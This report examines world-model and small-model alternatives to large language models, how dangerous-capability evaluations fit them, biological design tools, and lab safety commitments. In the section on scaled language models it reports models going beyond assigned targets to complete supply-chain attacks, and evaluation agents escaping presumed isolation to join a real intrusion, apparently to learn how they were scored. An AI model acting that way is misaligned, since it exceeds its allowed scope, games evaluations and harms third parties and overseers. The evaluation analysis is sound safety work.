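If a planner's encodings mix up an object's position with its colour, its plan may fail when the colour changes. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved that one version of JEPA avoids this mix-up under certain conditions.

Suppose a scene has hidden variables z, such as the angles of a robot's joints. A camera turns them into an image by some unknown process, and an encoder turns the image into h(z). LeJEPA training pulls together the encodings of two related views, such as nearby video frames. It also forces the encodings as a whole to follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, of the same width in every direction. The proof shows that the best possible encoder is then

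h(z) = Qz

where Q is a rotation or reflection. The encoding contains the true variables, just measured along different axes.

The reason is that distortion makes the two views harder to match. Let ρ be the correlation between a variable's values in the two views. Any encoding can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on that add up to 1. The correlation between the two encodings is

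w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

Because ρ is less than 1, each higher power of ρ is smaller, and the total is highest when the encoding is entirely linear. If ρ is 0.9, a linear encoding has a correlation of 0.9 and a purely quadratic one has 0.81.

For the guarantee to hold, the hidden variables must be independent of each other, have the same distribution in both views, and change from one view to the next by a predictable amount plus random noise. The paper proves that they must also be Gaussian. Under these conditions, planning with the encodings gives the same actions as planning with the hidden variables themselves, as long as the quantity being minimised doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

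Real scenes often break these conditions. For example, the position of a cup depends on the position of the hand holding it. Klindt and colleagues also proved that accuracy declines gradually when training falls short of its targets, but that proof still assumes a Gaussian world.

One experiment tested the theory on a simulated arm with two joints, giving the encoder only images of the arm. When the arm's poses were drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution and the two views were closely correlated, the joint angles explained 95% of the variation in the encodings (an R² of 0.95). With data from 10,000 episodes in which a trained program steered the arm towards goals, the overall R² never exceeded 0.5, although a linear formula could still recover one joint's angle from the encodings with an R² of 0.87. The goal-directed data violated several of the theory's conditions at once, so the experiment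 doesn't show which of them mattered most.

This is inconvenient for a company that wants to train on real data, because most of that data shows people pursuing goals, such as cooking or driving, and factories won't let a robot move its arm at random for months. But a model can be useful without the theorem's guarantee. V-JEPA 2 moved the cup after learning about actions from recordings of people operating a robot, using a training method the theorem doesn't cover.

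### How easily the models fail

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common set of tests because research groups had been writing their own versions of the same software. LeCun is a co-author, so these findings come from people who favour the approach. In the main test, Push-T, a simulated agent has to push a T-shaped block into position.

Under familiar conditions, the JEPA-style world model LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time, and DINO-WM, a world model that relies on a pretrained image encoder, succeeded 92% of the time. PLDM, another JEPA-style model, scored 78%, compared with 75% for a simple program that imitated expert examples. On a second task, moving a cube, the imitation program scored 84%, higher than both JEPA-style models, which scored 72% and 62%.

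The researchers then changed the appearance of the Push-T scene. The success rates for this test were:

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the agent | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of the agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

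The starting scores are well below those in the first test, so the falls should be measured from 50.8%, not 94%. They are still severe. Repainting the background doesn't change how the block moves, yet it cut the success rate of both JEPA models by almost nine-tenths. Other changes affected the two models differently. A new agent colour hardly affected DINO-WM, and PLDM handled a new agent shape.

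The size of a model's prediction errors also gave little indication of whether its plans would work, because the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even in very unfamiliar scenes. A developer therefore can't assume from a model's prediction accuracy that it will plan well or badly.

The news site Tech Times suggests that the two papers' findings may be connected, because goal-directed training could produce the distorted encodings that make models brittle. This is plausible, but neither paper tests it. Training on too few colours would be a simpler explanation for the failures in the repainted scenes.

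### Newer results and industrial robots

More recent evidence from LeCun's group is more about what models represent than what they can do. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, describes a study posted on 29 October 2026 in which LeCun and Balestriero say that a small model with good training data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. If that holds up, it supports LeCun's case that size isn't all that matters, but it wouldn't show that the small model could carry out a longer or more harmful task.

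AMI Labs itself has shown little. In September its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

Even in robotics, companies that scale language models are strong competitors. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Google built the first Gemini Robotics models on its Gemini language model. The 96% can't be compared directly with V-JEPA 2's scores, because sorting familiar parts on a production line is a different job from moving a cup in an unfamiliar lab. Still, the result suggests that world-model labs have no clear lead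 in the field where their approach should help most.

### Small networks that solve puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model, the 7-million-parameter network from Samsung, is the best-known example of a small model beating large ones. It keeps two sets of numbers, z_H and z_L, which act roughly as a draft answer and working notes. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) gives the updates as

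z_L ← f(z_L, z_H + x)

z_H ← f(z_H, z_L)

where x is the encoded puzzle and f is a small transformer. The model updates its notes several times, revises the draft and then starts another cycle. The same f does both jobs. An earlier design, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, used two networks with 27 million parameters in total.

The main tests were ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, which are sets of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reported that its network scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 40.3% for the earlier design, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It scored higher on both tests than most language models at the time, including DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters.

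Large language models have since overtaken the small network. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has verified ARC-AGI-1 scores of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle, and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5. The small network's results still show that this kind of reasoning doesn't require a large language model.

The comparison was also uneven. People can ask a language model to do many thousands of things besides ARC puzzles, whereas Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles. The ARC training data included the worked examples that accompany the test puzzles, though not the answers to the test puzzles themselves. Each network takes in a grid and produces a grid, so it can't follow written instructions, and a network trained on Sudoku can't solve a maze. To make something dangerous this way, a developer would need a harmful task that fits a fixed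 format and has answers a computer can check, along with examples to train on.

### Efficient language models

Liquid AI's and Inception's models could more easily be used for harm because they can already read instructions and write code. There is little evidence on how they compare with the leading models, since most comparisons come from the companies themselves and are with models of similar size or speed. For example, Liquid AI's LFM3 did well at using tools in a comparison with another small model, and Inception compared Mercury 2 with Gemini 3 Flash, which Google sells for its speed and low price rather than as its most capable model.

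These results suggest that the new designs are useful and cost less, but they do not show that the designs match the best models in reasoning. PYMNTS reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with a score of 65. Both models come from companies that have spent heavily on scaling.

The strength of Liquid AI's models in using tools deserves some attention, because an agent attacks a network by calling tools. But the agent also has to understand what the tools return, notice mistakes and follow a plan over many steps, and a model that formats commands well may do all of this badly. Any tester with a copy of the weights can measure these abilities separately.

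### What scaled language models have done

The evidence that large language models can be dangerous goes well beyond benchmark scores. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's usual filters for cyber requests. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), in 29.2% of runs the model went beyond its assigned targets and, without being asked, completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that others rely on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. The environment was simulated and the filters were off, so these rates don't predict how often the public version would do this.

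In July 2026, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and believed that they were isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in a real intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

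OpenAI has since limited another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. The ability to find such flaws helps both defenders fixing software and attackers trying to break into it.

No published experiment with a JEPA model or a tiny puzzle solver has shown anything close to this. According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence”* (2026), LeCun repeated at Sciences Po in Paris in September that language models won't lead to human-like intelligence, and he also doubted that they could endanger humanity at all. He could be right about human-like intelligence, but the agents broke in at Hugging Face without it.

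### How much follows for the labs

The published world models probably pose little risk of catastrophe at present. It is harder to conclude the same about every lab pursuing an alternative approach, because some of them publish almost nothing. SSI would probably stay silent whether its research was going badly or very well, so its silence is barely evidence either way. According to Financial Express, AMI Labs planned to prioritise open-source code releases, so a long silence from that company would be slightly more informative, though it could publish its tools and keep its best model private. Another difficulty is that V-JEPA 2 dates from 2025, and two of its creators, LeCun and Rabbat, have since had a billion dollars to build something better.

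A large gap on a benchmark also doesn't show how long it will take to close. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the tiny network's 45% on ARC-AGI-1, and a Gemini model reached 98% the following year. Language models had a well-tested route to improvement. It isn't clear that world models have one, though there are some early signs. Assran and colleagues tested how well V-JEPA 2 could predict what a person in a kitchen video would do one second later, and counted a prediction as correct if the right action was among the model's top five. When the encoder grew from 300 million to 1 billion parameters, the score, averaged across types of action, rose from 32.7% to 38%. That is encouraging for the approach, but the result comes from only three model sizes and doesn't measure longer plans.

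A lab that builds world models can also combine them with language models. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model and scored 84% on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos, which was the best result at the time for a system of about 8 billion parameters. The encoder improved the language model's vision but didn't let it plan with the robot predictor. They suggest a closer combination as future work, which could let people give the robot its goals in words instead of pictures.

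The danger of such a combination would depend on what the world model had learned to predict. A model of how objects move on a table would help control a robot but would be no use for hacking. The planning method could be used outside robotics, since it needs only a starting state, a goal and a way to predict what each action will do. In principle, a lab could train a world model on commands and how computer networks respond to them, then let a language model choose the goals. None of the experiments described here tried this, and it would add to the risk only if it worked better than the planning that language models already do. The lab wouldn't have to train the language model itself, because it could add its planner to a downloaded one that already writes code and uses tools.

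## Whether tests for dangerous capabilities work on other kinds of model

A lab that connected its planner to a language model would have to test the combined system to learn whether it was dangerous. Developers and governments have spent several years designing tests for dangerous capabilities in language models. The general method could work on other kinds of model, but most of the existing tasks could not be used on them. A careless tester might call a model safe only because it couldn't take the test.

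### How a dangerous-capability test works

A test starts from a threat scenario, which describes how someone could use a model to cause severe harm, or how the model could cause it on its own. The developer sets a capability level at which that harm becomes much more likely, and chooses tasks that a model at that level should be able to do. Testers then try to get the model's best performance, which they call elicitation, and score the results. If the model has reached that level, or nobody can rule it out, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or hold the model back.

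METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of 12 companies. The scenarios they most often cover are cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and help with biological weapons. Nine of the frameworks define capability levels, and seven include plans for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing.

Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet are a typical example from biology. The company was testing whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use a weapon of mass destruction. The tests included a public set of biology questions and automated tasks related to acquiring pathogens. Anthropic also ran trials of how much the model helped novices. These trials give more direct evidence than a quiz score because they measure what people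 can do with the model. Under Anthropic's policy, testers are to assume that attackers may get around a model's refusals or steal its weights, so they also test versions without the usual safety training. The company concluded that the model had not reached this level of capability and released it with its standard safeguards.

xAI's framework, which METR quotes, has an example from cybersecurity. Outside testers gave xAI's models realistic attack tasks that required finding several weaknesses and exploiting them in sequence. The models did worse than a human professional, so xAI decided that training them to refuse harmful requests was enough for the time being. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra had a similar design.

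Scores depend heavily on elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic used flexible limits on the amount of text in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reported some weapons-related results as "pass@5", which means a model passes a task if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would have a 67% chance of passing (1 − 0.8⁵). OpenAI's framework treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

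### What the method assumes

Tests for dangerous capabilities are designed for models that take instructions in text and either answer in text or operate software. Liquid AI's and Inception's models fit this description. So does the general agent from the invented lab that doesn't disclose its method, though the lab would have to give testers access to it.

Test results for a model that kept learning after release could soon be out of date. OpenAI's framework partly deals with this by covering updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, but someone would first have to notice the gain.

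The method also assumes that the model is general. If a chatbot does badly on dozens of varied tasks, it will probably do badly on similar tasks that nobody tried, because a general model's skills tend to improve together. That inference fails for a narrow model, which can be excellent at one thing and useless at almost everything else, so testers have to know what it is good at before they can choose the right task.

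### A planner trained on video

The method fails for Meta's robot planner, V-JEPA 2, because none of the 12 frameworks in METR's comparison lists physical control as a separate threat, and most capability levels describe help that a model gives a person. A tester could still write a threat scenario in which a much better version of the planner sabotages factory machinery. But the capability level would have to describe what the planner can achieve itself, such as reaching a goal in an unfamiliar building without human help.

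The existing written tasks are no use here, so a tester would have to set goals as pictures, preferably in a simulator.

Better prompts are a standard way to improve a chatbot's performance, but a planner needs other kinds of help. Meta's researchers gave V-JEPA 2 pictures of intermediate steps and positioned the camera carefully. Without that help, a tester might have recorded repeated failures and concluded that the model couldn't plan. More time to search through possible actions could also raise its score.

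The most important thing to test is probably what a model can do after retraining. V-JEPA 2 learned about actions from less than 62 hours of robot video, so an attacker might be able to adapt it to a different machine with little footage. Testing only the released version would miss this.

Success rates are a reasonable score for a planner, while prediction error is not, because errors for successful and failed plans overlapped in the experiments by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues. However, success rates take many attempts to measure. If a model fails all of *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

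p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 20 attempts, the number Meta used for each task, p is about 14%. Getting it below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attempts. V-JEPA 2 needed almost five minutes of planning to move a cup, so 3,000 attempts at a task of that length would take around 240 hours of computing. That is feasible, especially if several computers share the work, but it would require a simulator realistic enough to give meaningful results.

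Deciding from test results whether a planner is dangerous would be the hardest part. With a chatbot, testers can compare novices who have the model with novices who don't, or compare the model with a professional hacker. But there is no agreed success rate at which a planner becomes dangerous, so a tester would have to justify one almost from scratch.

### Robots

Engineers have tested the physical safety of robots for decades, and many of their methods work whatever kind of model controls the robot. For example, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives limits on how hard a robot working beside people may press against different parts of the body. A tester can measure this force without knowing anything about the model.

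Safety Gym, which Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released at OpenAI in 2019, does something similar in simulation. A simulated robot has to reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. The benchmark records a reward for completing the task and a separate cost for unsafe events, and the aim is to

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

where d is the amount of unsafe behaviour the tester will accept. Keeping the two numbers apart prevents a fast but reckless robot from making up for collisions with speed. The test suits any controller that can turn the simulator's readings into movements, so a developer could adapt it for a planner built on a world model.

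SafeAgentBench, which Sheng Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests agents that use language models to plan household tasks in a simulator. Some of its 750 tasks are hazardous, and even the most cautious agent refused only about a tenth of the detailed hazardous tasks. This kind of test depends on language because it checks whether an agent recognises a dangerous instruction and declines it. V-JEPA 2 has no way to decline a goal, so a tester would have to check whether the software around it blocks dangerous goals.

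All three are mainly about harm a robot does by accident or by following a bad instruction, so a good result is weak evidence about deliberate misuse. A robot that moves precisely through a crowded room without touching anyone would do well in Safety Gym, but the same precision would make it more useful to someone who wanted to hurt a particular person. A dangerous-capability test would have to treat that skill as a possible warning sign.

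### Biological design models

The threat scenario for a biological design model is easy to write, because many frameworks already cover the development of new biological weapons. The test tasks are harder to write. Such a model may accept only a sequence or a protein structure, in which case testers can't use quiz questions. They could instead ask it to design something dangerous, but that could create the information that the test is meant to keep from attackers.

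Testers can instead measure how well the model changes a similar property in a harmless organism. They then have to judge whether the skill would transfer to a dangerous one. Scoring is also slow because a computer may wrongly predict that a design will work, so a laboratory has to check the prediction.

*Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, criticises early risk assessments for overlooking what is distinctive about AI-enabled biological tools. The usual safeguards also fit these tools poorly. Zakaria (2026) points out in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that rules written for language models concentrate on filtering content and refusing harmful requests. A request to a design model may be just a string of letters that doesn't show what the user wants.

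The most developed substitute for testing is a risk rating. In September 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools. The researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties, and assessed 57 of the most advanced. They rated each tool's capabilities relevant to misuse, and its maturity and availability, then combined the ratings into one score.

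RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 tools as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning that someone should follow up case by case. Several of the Red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape the immune system. According to Zakaria, over 60% of the Red tools (at least eight of the 13) are open source, so anyone can download them and it is too late to hold them back.

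The 23% rated Red is a share of tools the researchers picked for being advanced, so it doesn't apply to all 1,131. The index is for deciding which tools to examine first, and Zakaria recommends testing the priority tools in greater depth. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is building an observatory to keep the ratings up to date, with a calculator developers can use to assess their own tools. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a one-time rating would soon leave out much of the field.

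The same steps therefore need different substitutes for each kind of model:

| Step | Video-trained planner | Robot controller | Biological design model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Physical sabotage | Accidental injury or deliberate attack | Design of a more dangerous pathogen |
| Tasks | Goal pictures in a simulator | Movement around hazards | Harmless design problems |
| Elicitation | Longer search, intermediate goals, retraining | Retraining, and misleading commands if it takes language | Retraining, or an agent that operates the tool |
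| Score | Share of goals reached | Task reward and safety cost | Laboratory results or expert ratings |
| Decision | No agreed level | Product standards for accidents, little for misuse | Risk ratings with no legal force |

### Danger without much compute

Models for chemistry and biology are the best evidence that a system can be dangerous without being large or general. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported an experiment with a small model their company used to look for new medicines. In less than six hours, the model proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, although the researchers had not given the model those examples.

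The researchers made none of the molecules. The list included known weapons, which suggests that the predictions had some merit, but nobody showed that the new molecules would work or that an amateur could make them. The experiment is still a strong counterexample to the idea that only large, general models can produce dangerous information.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, addressed this kind of risk. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and how the models did in safety tests. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Even a small startup could afford a training run of that size. The invented biology lab's run, at 10^24 operations, would have been ten times the threshold.

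The genomic model Evo 2 shows how much difference the separate biological threshold made. It can predict the effects of genetic changes and help design sequences as long as a genome, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the biggest AI developers. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the usual formula, its training took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, about 20 times the order's biological threshold but only 2% of its general one.

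Even the lower threshold was a rough guide to risk. It would not have covered the 2022 drug-discovery model, which was far too small and learned from chemical structures rather than biological sequences. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* treats how well compute predicts the capability and risk of biological tools as an open question. A low threshold could require reports on many harmless models and still miss a small one trained on unusually sensitive data.

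### How serious the biological risk is

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published at the end of 2024, disputes that AI-enabled biological tools were an immediate danger at the time. It reviewed research on both language models and biological tools, and found that much of the research was speculative or used weak methods. In spring 2026, NTI reported "steady, incremental progress" in AI-enabled biological tools since its previous survey.

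There are also practical reasons to worry less about design models. A design model does one part of a long process, and its user must know which tool to choose, how to prepare the inputs and how to interpret the results. Someone then has to make the design in a laboratory. An expert might be able to do all that, but far fewer people are experts than have access to a chatbot.

Language models are weakening the protection that this need for expertise provides. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents could carry out initial interactions with biological tools. That is well short of designing a weapon, and they call for targeted tests of the agents' design abilities. But an agent that chose the tool and prepared the inputs would do some of the work that now requires an expert.

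The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing agents and biological tools together, because the combination may have abilities that neither shows alone. It also warns that an agent may ignore or disable a safeguard inside a tool. However, only 3% of 375 tools have any safeguards, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on that year's International AI Safety Report. NTI has proposed managed access, in which developers check that users are legitimate and set their level of access according to the risk.

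DNA synthesis offers another chance to intervene. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can check an order against known dangerous sequences before filling it. A design model could propose a sequence that behaves like a dangerous one but looks different. Recent tests cited by the Frontier Model Forum found that upgraded screening tools could detect some AI-altered sequences, though developers will have to keep adapting the tools. The forum also cites a June 2026 open letter supporting mandatory screening and record-keeping.

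Screening DNA orders makes regulating the models themselves less urgent, provided that companies do it. It wouldn't have helped with the toxic molecules of 2022, which nobody would make from DNA. World models have no obvious equivalent safeguard, because a robot carries out its planner's decisions directly, without an outside supplier who could inspect them first.

The biological precedent applies only in part to labs pursuing other approaches. Some biological tools are risky because of their subject. A model that predicts how a virus will change has learned something useful for making the virus more dangerous, whereas a world model trained on kitchens and warehouses has learned nothing comparable. But the precedent does show that low compute doesn't prove a model is safe.

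### How closely company frameworks follow language models

Some frameworks define their capability levels in terms that make sense only for a conversational model. Under Microsoft's framework, the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is low if a model doesn't respond to queries about developing and delivering an attack. A biological design model would meet that description because it can't respond to such queries. But the risk is high if a model gives an expert meaningful help in developing a new threat. A good design model might do that, so it could arguably fit both levels.

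xAI's test has a similar weakness. The company will release a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A JEPA model answers none of them and would pass. Amazon's level for these weapons refers to "expert-level, interactive instruction" for a non-expert, which describes a chatbot or something very like one.

When testing begins can also depend on language. Magic, a startup that makes coding models, promised to set up full dangerous-capability tests once its models scored more than 50% on a coding benchmark. That rule makes sense for Magic's own products, but a world-model lab that copied it would never have to start testing. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, presumes that a model is below its capability levels if it does worse on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that testers have found to be safely below them.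 This presumption depends heavily on which benchmarks count as relevant, since a design model would do worse than almost any chatbot on a written biology test.

Other frameworks describe the harm without specifying how a model might contribute to it. In one of Meta's scenarios, a group with extensive resources could develop a new biological agent meaningfully faster. OpenAI's most serious biological level applies if a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and complete the whole process without human intervention. Neither description requires the model to produce text. G42 explicitly mentions biological design tools, but acknowledges that there is less research on evaluating them and says it needs to develop new measures.

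These broader levels could apply to a new design without rewording, but the company would still have to invent the tests. Frameworks' testing rules are often written for language models even when the capability levels are not. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR used for its comparison, required testers to give a model at least basic extra training in following instructions and using tools, and to make it refuse less often. The policy has since reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

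### What the EU's code of practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it must assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
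- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

These risks are mostly described in terms of outcomes, although the entry on manipulation is written with conversation in mind and mentions repeated interactions with a model. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents and harm to critical infrastructure. The capabilities they should consider as possible sources of risk include long-term planning, learning new tasks and controlling physical systems. These three closely resemble the capabilities world-model labs hope to build.

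The code's testing requirements are also flexible. Test methods must be appropriate for the model and the risk, so a company could hardly argue in good faith that a set of biology questions was enough to test a robot planner. Question sets are only one example of a method, alongside simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. Testers should have access to a model's internal calculations where appropriate, which would be especially useful for a JEPA model. Companies should also interpret the code's commitments in light of their purpose, so that the code stays relevant as AI changes.

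A company with a new design would find it hard to misuse an exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer". The exemption lets a company skip some of the work if its model scores no higher than an already assessed model on relevant benchmarks, the company has found no materially different risk scenario, and no known difference in design could foreseeably increase the risk. A JEPA model might seem to meet the benchmark condition because it fails to answer questions, but it would still have to meet the other two.

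The flexible wording does not extend the code to more companies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting said that these obligations apply to providers of the most advanced models, and gave OpenAI's o3 as an example. This chapter would probably not apply to the invented video lab and biology lab, for the same reasons that the Act's rules on systemic risk do not.

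Even when the code covers a model, it applies only to risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That comparison is hard to make if a planning model controls machines better than any chatbot but can't write a sentence. The code also requires "state-of-the-art" tests, a standard that is much weaker where hardly any tests exist than where testers have years of experience.

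A company with an unusual model might also struggle to find qualified outsiders to test it. The code normally requires independent evaluators, but a company may go ahead without them if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

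## What the companies have signed, published and said

A lab that no law covers can still promise to test its models and manage severe risks, and governments have collected several sets of such promises since 2023. Labs pursuing other approaches seem to be missing from the main sets, including the commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the accord signed at the White House in September 2026.

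The table includes Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that looks for alternatives to scaling in methods inspired by evolution, such as combining existing models.

| Lab | Seoul commitments | Published safety framework | White House accord | What customers can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | None found, December 2025 | None found, December 2025 | Not a signatory | No product |
| World Labs | None found, December 2025 | None found, December 2025 | Not a signatory | Marble, which makes 3D scenes |
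| Liquid AI | None found, December 2025 | None found, December 2025 | Not a signatory | Small models to download |
| Inception | None found, December 2025 | None found, December 2025 | Not a signatory | Mercury 2, a language model |
| Sakana AI | None found, December 2025 | None found, December 2025 | Not a signatory | Research software |
| Safe Superintelligence | None found, December 2025 | None found, December 2025 | Not a signatory | No product |

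The entries for Seoul and for safety frameworks are based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of company policies, as of 6 December 2025. The index would not include frameworks published later or overlooked by METR. The date matters most for AMI Labs, which raised its billion dollars three months later. It is unconfirmed whether any of the six has signed the EU's code of practice or joined the Frontier Model Forum.

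### How each commitment gets its members

Sixteen companies initially agreed to the voluntary Seoul commitments and four joined later, each promising to publish a safety framework for severe risks. A year and a half after the summit, METR counted 12 that had done so. Six had published no such framework, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

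Some of the 20 companies also work on alternatives to large language models. A Samsung laboratory made the Tiny Recursive Model, NVIDIA makes the Cosmos world model, and Meta developed V-JEPA 2. When LeCun left Meta to set up AMI Labs, his research moved from a company with a published framework to one with no known framework. This probably made little practical difference, since none of the frameworks METR compared lists physical control as a separate threat. AMD's purchase of World Labs won't bring World Labs under the Seoul commitments or the White House accord, because AMD hasn't signed either.

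An earlier set of promises, published by the Biden administration in July 2023, also had 16 companies, but not the same 16. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* names Adobe, Apple, Palantir and Salesforce among them, but none of the six labs in the table. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), World Labs and AMI Labs did not exist in July 2023. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said yes. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected companies to feel less federal pressure and to give safety a lower priority.

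The EU's code of practice mainly attracts companies with duties under the AI Act, so a lab that only does research has little reason to sign. When the Frontier Model Forum was founded in 2023, it opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, which would exclude a lab that has deployed nothing.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

Companies appear to have joined the White House accord by invitation. On 29 September 2026 the White House brought executives together to discuss AI regulation, and six companies signed the accord afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA.

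The accord asks for four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

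The internal controls apply during training as well as deployment. If SSI joined, its promises would therefore cover unreleased models, which many of the legal duties do not cover.

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding. A summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to apply to the broader AI industry. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this approach with the government review of models that the president ordered in June. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but lawmakers would then have to decide which other companies to include.

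On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories to set dates. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are also to announce by then how they will implement their internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

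The auditor deadline covers only the accord's six signatories. SpaceX, which owns xAI, now represents it. Microsoft and Amazon haven't signed, but both have published safety frameworks, so a company's absence from the accord doesn't mean it has an unusual approach or ignores safety.

The signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for auditing standards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. These standards will probably suit language-model agents best. Infosecurity Magazine links the accord's wording on hacking to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments. Auditing a robot planner would require different tests, and the companies with the most reason to develop them are mostly outside the group.

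### Government review before release

The government's review of new models is separate from the accord and began earlier. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process for "covered frontier models" after reports that new models could find and exploit software flaws at scale (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*).

The companies had less choice about the government's actions that month. Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline to comply with a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June the administration allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI said only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI agreed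 to this as a temporary step but objected to it as a long-term default.

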